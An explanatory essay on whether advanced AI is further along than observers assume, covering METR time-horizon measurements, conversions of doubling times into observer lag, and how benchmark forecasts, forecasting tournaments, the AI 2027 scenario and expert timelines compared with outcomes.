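# Whether Advanced AI Is Generally Further Along Than Observers Assume

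## What the claim says and how to test it

Language models are computer programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to produce new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them, as do newer tools that write software or carry out research tasks. People who follow the field often say that these systems are more advanced than the public, the experts or the forecasters believe. This could well be true, but nobody can check it without first specifying whose beliefs are meant and what those beliefs are.

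Someone who tried a free chatbot once, about a year ago, and caught it inventing a museum in her town will have one view of what AI can do. A programmer who pays for a coding agent and runs it every working day, often on jobs that used to take him an afternoon, will have a view that barely overlaps with hers. Neither is being foolish, since they used different systems on different tasks at different times. The programmer knows what his tool does with code, but he may be quite wrong about how it would handle a museum guide.

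The programmer probably uses a frontier model, one of the most capable that exist at the time, while the free chatbot may have run on a weaker one. His tool is also an agent, which means that software around the model lets it open files, run programs, read the error messages and try again over many steps, instead of answering once. Researchers compare such systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored the same way for every model. A benchmark is useful only for a short time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%, and a very good model and a better one both score 100%, so a benchmark can distinguish models only when their scores fall in between.

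An observer is anyone who holds an estimate of what AI can do. Observers underestimate AI if their estimate is lower than a later measurement, and overestimate it if their estimate is higher. Scoring an observer therefore requires knowing whose estimate it is, which ability it concerns, what date it refers to, and what counts as the measurement. People tend to forget to specify the measurement. A score on self-contained programming exercises and the share of a company's real work that an agent finishes are both measures of "coding ability", but they give very different results.

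### Four claims in one sentence

"AI can do more today than people think" is a claim about present ability. It is the easiest version to test, because a tester can ask an observer for a numerical estimate of a model's performance, run the model, and compare the result with the estimate.

"AI improves faster than people think" is a claim about the rate of improvement, which an observer can get wrong even if she is right about the current level of ability. Suppose she knows exactly what the best model can do this December but believes that its ability doubles every seven months when it really doubles every four. A year later, her estimate has grown 3.3-fold and the models have improved 8-fold, so her estimate is too low by a factor of 2.4. After two years, it is too low by a factor of about 6. Someone who regularly reads AI news a year late has the rate right but always underestimates the level.

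"AI is closer to some milestone than people think" is a claim about a future date, and whether it is true depends very much on the milestone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews forecasts of artificial general intelligence, defined roughly as AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It separates three things that such forecasts often mix: what the technology can do, how far the economy has adopted it, and how much society has changed as a result. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Changes of wording within a single definition could move the answers by ten to fifteen years. An observer could easily put one of these dates too late and the other too early, and nobody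 can check either yet.

The claim that "AI is inwardly more sophisticated than people think" is about understanding, or even self-awareness. Task scores do not settle it, because testers record only whether the model succeeded, and a system might pass every software test without being aware of itself.

People can easily treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the next. In November 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. That finding is about the rate of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi then observed that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which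 AI builds better AI, less than a year away. This second claim is about a milestone, and it depends on the further assumption that nothing slows the acceleration, which thezvi concedes might be false.

### The time horizon

Percentage scores are a poor guide to how far off an observer's estimate is, because nobody knows whether going from 60% to 70% on a benchmark is a larger or smaller step than going from 80% to 90%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed a scale that uses a familiar unit, time.

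They assembled 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. At the short end, a person needs three seconds to pick out which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56. One of the long tasks, rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs some thirty times faster, takes eight hours. The researchers then gave the same tasks to AI agents, about eight times each, marked every run as a success or a failure, and fitted this curve for each agent:

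$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability and gives one half at zero. When *t* equals *h*, the predicted success rate is therefore 50%, so *h* is called the agent's 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 80%. With natural logarithms, it equals *h* multiplied by e^(−1.39/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

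The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days, or roughly every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the exercise with 228 tasks and found faster growth among recent models, with the horizon doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The newest measurements, from November 2026, are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated public models for METR on a suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

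The measure is easy to misread. A two-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds about half the time, on average, at tasks that take people two hours. It doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. The explanatory notes to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* give the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Two users could therefore give the same model jobs of the same length and honestly reach opposite opinions of it.

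The comparison with humans also makes AI look somewhat more capable than it is, because METR's professionals started each task without prior context, like a new hire. When Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors fix issues in METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are so contrived, and the sample of people so small and biased, that the chart shows almost nothing of substance. That seems too strong. Kwa and colleagues found that agents do worse on messier tasks, those with unclear feedback or a changing environment, but performance on the messier half of their tasks improved at a similar pace. Witkin's objection casts more doubt on the level of ability the chart shows than on the trend. It also applies more to long tasks, because as of January 2026 METR had timed humans on only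 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the others.

### From an error to a lag

If ability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*a*/*d*) in *a* months. An impression that was correct *a* months ago is now too low by that factor. For a 12-month-old impression, the factor is 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, if *d* = 7, and 2³, or 8, if *d* = 4. Seven months is the long-run doubling time that Kwa and colleagues measured, and four months is close to METR's January 2026 figure of 4.3 months for models since 2023. The factors from other published rates vary widely.

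| Models covered | Doubling time | A 12-month-old impression is too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days (6.8 months) | 3.4 |
| Since 2023, as of January 2026 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 6.9 |
| Since 2024, as of January 2026 | 89 days (2.9 months) | 17 |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 |

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, makes the same conversion for a doubling every 3.5 months and also gets about tenfold growth a year. It warns that the tasks are all coding tasks, which AI companies focus on.

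The formula can also be inverted to calculate an observer's lag, meaning how many months ago their estimate would have been right. If the true horizon is *F* times the estimate, the lag is *d* × log₂ *F*. Somebody who thinks the best agents can manage one-hour jobs, when they can manage eight-hour jobs, is three doublings behind. That is a lag of 12 months at *d* = 4 and 21 months at *d* = 7, so the same error corresponds to a shorter lag when progress is faster.

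Expressing errors in months also shows how precise the measure is. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had cut its recent horizon estimates by up to 20%. At *d* = 4 that is little more than one month, which hardly matters to an observer who is a year out of date. The uncertainty about a single model can be much larger. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, but Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and METR had too few harder ones to find its limit. An observer who said 5 hours and another who said 66 would be about 15 months apart, and the data could not show which was closer to the truth.

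The answer changes even more when the measure changes. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark horizons with records of how agents perform on real work inside two AI companies. Agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark-based figures were 33 and 41 times longer. That gap is just over five doublings, or some 20 months at *d* = 4, which is well above the error of the person with the year-old impression. The comparison is rough. The benchmark figures are extrapolations from a general capability index, the OpenAI number includes Naam's own adjustment, and part of the gap must come from the difference between contractors and people who know the code. Even so, an observer who says that agents can reliably do 15 minutes of work is about right by OpenAI's records but far too low by the benchmark.

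### Four difficulties

AI models are far above people on some tasks and below them on others that look similar, so their progress isn't a single line that an observer can be behind. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for agents working on their own on the company's research. To an outsider, all of these tasks are engineering at one company, but the agents succeeded at 79% of those that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of those that involved launching a training run, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a similar split in METR's November update. Models kept improving on tasks with checkable answers, but when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.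 The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Progress is also faster in some areas than in others. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the model's answers and reward correct ones during training, and cautioned that other abilities may not have sped up. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. With a doubling time of *d* = 4 months, one order of magnitude equals about 13 months of progress. The same observer can be two years behind on AI's coding ability and overestimate its research judgment, and there is no agreed way to combine the two errors into one verdict.

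A second difficulty is that "further along than you think" can't be true or false until you have said what you think. OpenAI reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. A reader may find this astonishing or about what they expected, but neither reaction is evidence. If the reader had written down "30%" beforehand, we could calculate that the guess was 16 points too low. If the rise was steady, the guess would have been right in early May, so it was about five months behind. Forecasts that people recorded in advance and scored afterwards therefore carry more weight than recollections of what they expected.

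Recollections are also a biased sample. A user who sees an agent do something she thought impossible tells her colleagues, but she tells nobody when it fails as she expected. After a few years, the stories are all about AI being underestimated. However, people who have got used to a tool also forget that they once underrated it. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, observed that abilities that would have startled people a year earlier had become footnotes in product updates, which makes it hard to keep a calibrated view of how fast ability grows. Even written accounts of the old trend contain errors. Newsroom America and Faisal both wrote that METR's original chart showed a doubling about every four months, but Kwa and colleagues had reported seven. Memory can therefore exaggerate past underestimates or erase them, and people can't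 tell from their own recollections which has happened.

The last difficulty is explaining why a bias would persist. An observer is calibrated if her probabilities match events, so that about seven in ten of the things she thinks 70% likely happen. If she notices that her estimates of AI have been three times too low every year, she will multiply the next one by three to remove the bias. Fast progress alone therefore can't explain a lasting bias, since observers can allow for a speed they know about. Some observers may never learn how their guesses turned out. Progress may be accelerating, so that last year's correction is too small for this year. Or the best evidence may be inside companies, where few people can see it.

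These explanations predict different things. If missing feedback is the cause, people who check their guesses should do much better than people who don't. If acceleration is the cause, even experts' estimates should be too low while growth speeds up and too high once it slows. If secrecy is the cause, employees of AI companies should guess more accurately than outsiders.

The reaction to METR's assessment of Anthropic is a small test case. thezvi argued that anyone who made a major update on reading it had previously made a mistake. By this account, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, against METR's estimate of about 2, with an interval from 1.3 to 3. A single case is too little to support thezvi's inference, because even calibrated people are surprised about as often as they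 said they would be. A long run of surprises in the same direction would be stronger evidence. The episode does show that well-informed people can underestimate progress, so public ignorance cannot be the only explanation. But anyone who adopts "always further along than you think" as a rule and keeps raising their estimate will eventually overestimate.

### Gaps in the public record

All of these tests require a public record good enough to score observers against. Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from that record, found that the data could not support the forecasts, and instead published an audit of the data, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*. The audit covers 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events up to 12 August 2026.

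Many forecasts assume that ability grows with training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. Testing this requires systems with public figures for both, and Costa found seven. Companies with closed models mostly do not disclose compute, and 19 of the 27 closed systems in the sample have no figure, including every one released in 2026. The 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, all have a compute figure, but none has a METR time horizon to measure ability.

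Costa also compared the two versions of METR's own scale, using the seven models for which the audit had both figures. On a logarithmic scale, the slope between old and new was 1.206, so a gap of one doubling on the old version becomes a gap of 2.3 times on the new. An observer who had learned the old numbers would seem to have fallen further behind, even with the same beliefs. Seven models are too few to estimate the slope precisely, and its 95% interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39. Costa calculated that it would take about 31 models to detect a 10% distortion with any confidence. Small changes in the testing set-up also matter. When METR moved its unchanged original tasks from one software environment to another, the estimate for o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78. Part of that may be noise, but METR concluded that the old set-up had brought out slightly more of what the model could do. This is an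 effect of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability.

The third gap is dependence on a single source. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa calculates that the record is about as diverse as one with 1.85 equally large sources. If METR's tasks suit language models unusually well or poorly, every lag calculated from them is wrong in the same direction, and rereading the same chart will not reveal the error. The sample is hand-picked, so these shares describe only the audit, not the whole literature on AI evaluation. Still, most of the calculations above depend on the time horizon.

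Costa recommends that forecasters state the target, the benchmark and its version, the exact model with its tools and computing budget, and how much their sources depend on one another. An observer's estimate of present ability should include much the same information. The audit covers only public evidence, and developers may know considerably more. METR saw some of that private evidence at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

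## Forecasts of AI progress compared with what happened

The oldest forecasts of AI were too optimistic, whereas people today complain that forecasts underestimate progress. In 1965, Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that over a third placed it 15 to 25 years away, and that experts and amateurs gave similar dates.

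Nobody can score a long-range forecast of AI progress until its date arrives, often many years later. Since 2021, forecasters have also put probabilities on benchmark scores a year or two ahead, and the dates for several of those forecasts have now passed.

### Benchmark contests from 2021 to 2023

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley set up a contest on Hypermind, a website that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of mathematics contest problems, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. The other two involved recognising actions in video clips and classifying images subtly altered to fool the classifier.

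Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) compares forecasts for June 2022 with the results. The forecasters expected the best system to score 12.7% on the MATH benchmark, and it scored 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than predicted on video recognition and slower than predicted on altered images.

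The forecasters' error on MATH is more striking because their forecast had seemed bold. The best system in 2021 scored 6.9%, and they predicted a little over 50% for June 2025. Steinhardt thought at the time that this was surprisingly high, but AI systems reached that score three years early.

The result of 50.3% appeared on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. Until then, the record had been about 7%. If Steinhardt had set the deadline a day earlier, the forecasters would have been 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low. Benchmark records move in jumps, so whether a single forecast is too high or too low can depend on the deadline. The size of the error is more informative, since an error of 38 points is much harder to explain by an unlucky deadline.

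Steinhardt considered whether his forecasters were just bad at forecasting. Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution they could enter, which would make them look overconfident. But he had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast of MATH in 2026 from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, who could enter any distribution. The score of 50.3% was at about their 75th percentile, so they gave only a one-in-four chance of anything higher by 2026. Steinhardt suspected that the median machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. When his group first released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond any model.

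A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested that the forecasters might have given less weight to the low scores on MATH in 2021. Hardly anyone had tried to get a language model to do well on it by then, so a low score was weak evidence of what models could do with more effort. On an older benchmark, LAMBADA, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the paper that introduced it. The reader thought the forecasters should have given even a score of 80% on MATH more than a 5% chance, but acknowledged saying this with hindsight.

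Forecasts for the second year were more accurate. Steinhardt registered his own in July 2022 and scored them in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). The MATH record rose to 69.6%, the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had been slightly too high. He had been slightly too low on MMLU, where the result fell at his 66th percentile. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did a little better than he did. The Hypermind forecasters, who had by then seen how badly they missed the year before, did well on MATH but again put almost no probability on the MMLU result. Their median for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had already pointed out that combining two existing methods would probably give 74.2%. Part of their error therefore came from predicting the next year's record from an out-of-date idea of the current one.

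Steinhardt also checked his reasoning. He had listed several improvements that could raise the MATH score and thought that those likely to happen would add about 14 points. Nearly all of them happened, and he had forgotten that future models would train on more data as well as being bigger. His list alone would have led him to about 64%, too low by more than 5 points. His forecast came closer because he had also looked at the overall trend. Anyone who adds up only the advances they can name will tend to underestimate progress, because they leave out the ones they haven't thought of.

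### The 2022 tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred, including one on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

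| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How strongly these numbers count against the forecasters depends on how independent the four outcomes were. They clearly weren't independent, because a better language model usually improves on all of these tests at once. If they had been, we could multiply the probabilities, which would give the whole set a chance of about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 500 by the experts'. If we instead treat the outcomes as a single event to which the superforecasters gave 9.7%, then a calibrated forecaster should expect events given that probability to happen about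 one time in ten. The right probability for the superforecasters is somewhere between these two figures, and nearer 9.7%.

Some of the superforecasters' error again came from not knowing how capable AI already was. Steinhardt noted that in the first stage of the tournament, their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, when the record had just reached 50% or was about to. They later raised their forecasts, and at least one participant cited the 12.7% forecast and 50.3% result from Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress. The group still gave only a 9.3% chance to the actual outcome.

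The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Across all the questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups.

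Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and continuing the current trend. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule. This result covers all 38 questions, many of which were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Assuming no change would have produced a very inaccurate forecast for the MATH benchmark.

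### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers to predict the state of AI a year later. The 421 participants were not typical. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Here are their median forecasts, as Epoch AI reported them.

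| Quantity | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; a strong human solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
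| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for the first two benchmarks were almost exactly right, but FrontierMath became much easier to forecast partway through the survey, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and the record jumped from 2% to 24%. On OSWorld, the median forecast was fairly close to the outcome of 66.3% that Epoch AI first published, but a later correction to 72.6% doubled the error.

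The forecasters who explained their low forecasts for Cybench mostly said that the tasks were hard, without extrapolating from past scores. Many also wrongly thought that AI companies would avoid advertising how well their models could hack. For SWE-bench Verified, the forecasters expected companies to train specifically for a popular test and scores to climb quickly towards the ceiling. Epoch AI still considers those arguments sound and has no firm explanation for why scores stopped near 81%, since various models have together solved 87% of the problems.

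The largest error in the survey was on revenue, which forecasters underestimated by a factor of 1.9. Nearly half of that error (on a logarithmic scale) came from the organisers' starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024. The real total in December was about $6.4 billion, or 1.36 times as much. The rest of the error came from the growth forecast. Forecasters predicted that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4, but it grew by a factor of 4.8 from the corrected figure, or 1.40 times as much as they predicted.

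Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, 40% for persuasion and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised its ratings in every area except persuasion, which it stopped rating in April 2025, leaving that question unanswered. Forecasters correctly expected that models would struggle to invent new kinds of biological threat, but wrongly doubted that models could meaningfully help people with basic training.

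Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third of the 421 forecasters. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reported that she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, and had underestimated revenue, which she forecast at about $17 billion. She described this as the reverse of the conventional wisdom that people underrate benchmark progress and overrate usefulness. Forecasters who expected very powerful AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest, but were no more accurate.

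### When extrapolation falls behind

The tournament makes continuing the trend look like a good policy. For AI, this depends on whether the trend holds. Epoch AI tested this with a scale that combines many benchmarks, so that a single line can run through years in which individual tests came and went. The researchers assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

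where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how quickly scores rise as capability grows, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the time-horizon calculation. They fitted all of these numbers at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

A straight line through the best models up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer and which companies began releasing then. The researchers chose that date because they expected extrapolation to do badly there, so the test is weak evidence about a typical year. When they estimated from the data where the slope changed, they found a break in April 2024, with growth of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. An observer who kept to the old slope for a year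 after the break would end up about six months behind actual progress.

It is less certain that the break is real. In simulated data with no acceleration, the same method falsely detected a break 38% of the time on average. However, Kwa and colleagues, using different tasks, had also noticed that time horizons seemed to grow faster from 2024.

Forecasts that estimate each cause of progress separately can also be wrong. In 2020, Cotra forecast powerful AI by estimating how much computation companies would buy, what it would cost, and how efficiently they would use it. According to a retrospective by the writer Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she and the researcher Tom Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation. But they greatly underestimated improvements in algorithms, which Alexander says turned out to be about 200%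 a year.

### The AI 2027 scenario

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a detailed story in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within about three years. The authors included many figures that they could check later, and in February 2026 they graded their predictions for 2025.

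The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the pace of progress on each quantity with the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, and finds that overall progress was roughly 65% as fast as predicted. SWE-bench Verified was one of the worst misses. The scenario had the record score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion a year against a prediction of $18 billion.

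The 65% figure depends quite a lot on the averaging method. It gives equal weight to each category of prediction. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of the 15 are about computing power, which the authors didn't want to dominate the result. Whether coding time horizons were on schedule also depends on which forecast is used for comparison. They grew 1.04 times as fast as a central path in the authors' original model, but 0.66 times as fast as the path in their published graph, which contained an error.

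A writer at Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflects benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The most important quantity in the story is how much AI speeds up AI research, and the authors themselves estimated that this had reached only 17% of what they had predicted. One of them answered that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's forecast. Both points seem accurate to me, but the first is more serious because the rest of the plot depends on that speed-up.

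Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a co-author of the scenario, suggests reading *AI 2027* as a scenario at the 80th percentile of speed rather than a best guess. Kokotajlo's own median for the key events had already slipped to 2028 when the scenario came out. An 80th-percentile scenario should be too fast about four times in five, so progress at 65% of its pace doesn't show that its authors had overestimated AI.

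In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead graded the scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and put the pace at 70–90%. Part of the rise may come from their dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. Their biggest error, which the forecasters in the 2025 survey also made, was to expect many more Americans to name AI or technology as a top national problem than actually did.

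### Forecasts for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The longest reported at the time was under five hours. In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by early March Cotra had abandoned her forecast. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she wrote that agents' time horizons would probably exceed 100 hours by December.

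When she changed her mind, nobody had yet measured a horizon above 24 hours, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain. She relied partly on results for individual tasks. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours, at least some of the time. Her revised view seems justified, since by November Faisal was reporting that the best models could finish tasks of about a working week. That is around the 80th percentile of her January forecast, so the forecast was too low, but not wildly so.

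Cotra had also listed ten tasks, an easier one and a harder one in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of 2026 and about a 20% chance of managing each harder one. She scored them on 13 August in another Planned Obsolescence post, with help from two AI models.

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
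| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: clearly not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes: not done |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent long text game: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: done "in spirit" |

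Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. A rough count gives a similar answer, but only if it includes two doubtful cases. Her probabilities implied that five milestones would be met by December, so with 60% of the period gone, about three would be due if they arrived evenly. Four had been met if we include the visual novel and the mathematics paper, but only two if we don't, which would be behind schedule. The visual novels on sale probably involved more human help than she allowed, and AI agents had found new mathematical results but may not have been able to write them up well. The differences between areas are clearer, with mathematics well ahead of her forecast and logistics and video roughly on track.

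The clearest underestimate of the year came from a much larger panel. Between 20 April and 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public to predict the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

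The median expert's forecast implies a doubling time of about seven months, since going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in 8.4 months takes 1.18 doublings. That matches Kwa and colleagues' long-run figure, so the median expert seems to have extended the older trend. METR's newer doubling time of 4.3 months would have given about 5.8 hours by the end of the year.

Their longer-term forecast implied even slower progress. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. If the horizon were 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and doubled every seven months, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, so the experts must have expected progress to slow sharply. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons for older models. If that still holds, a 50% horizon of one working week implies an 80%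 horizon of roughly seven to ten hours, and AI may already have reached the level the median expert expected in 2030.

Predictions have also differed on when AI would match the best human forecasters. Nate Silver, known for his election forecasts, thought it would take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a result that would make Cowen right. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, disputes that result in *Not So Fast*. It says that it hasn't seen language models equal superforecasters in its client work, though it concedes that the sample is small. It also points to Metaculus, whose professional forecasters have beaten the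 models in every quarterly competition. Silver's estimate looks too long either way, but whether Cowen was right depends on which comparison one accepts.

### Dates that moved back and forth

Forecasts of distant milestones can't be scored yet, but their revisions are informative. If a forecaster uses evidence well, the direction of her next revision should be unpredictable, because if she knows she will think AI is closer next year, she should think it is closer now. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the years by which Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have given AI a 50% chance of matching top human experts at virtually all mental work.

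| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | 2035 |

Until April 2025, every revision in Lifland's column brought the date closer. He made the first after he "badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU". Repeated revisions in the same direction suggest that he was correcting too little each time. Both men then moved their dates later, as did others. Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast about AI and other global problems, described a wave of short forecasts after the first reasoning models and a shift toward longer ones in the second half of 2025.

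In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved the dates in the table about a year and a half earlier. Coding had progressed faster over the previous three to five months than the group expected, and Kokotajlo now thought that time horizons were doubling every 4 months, rather than every 5.5 as he had previously assumed.

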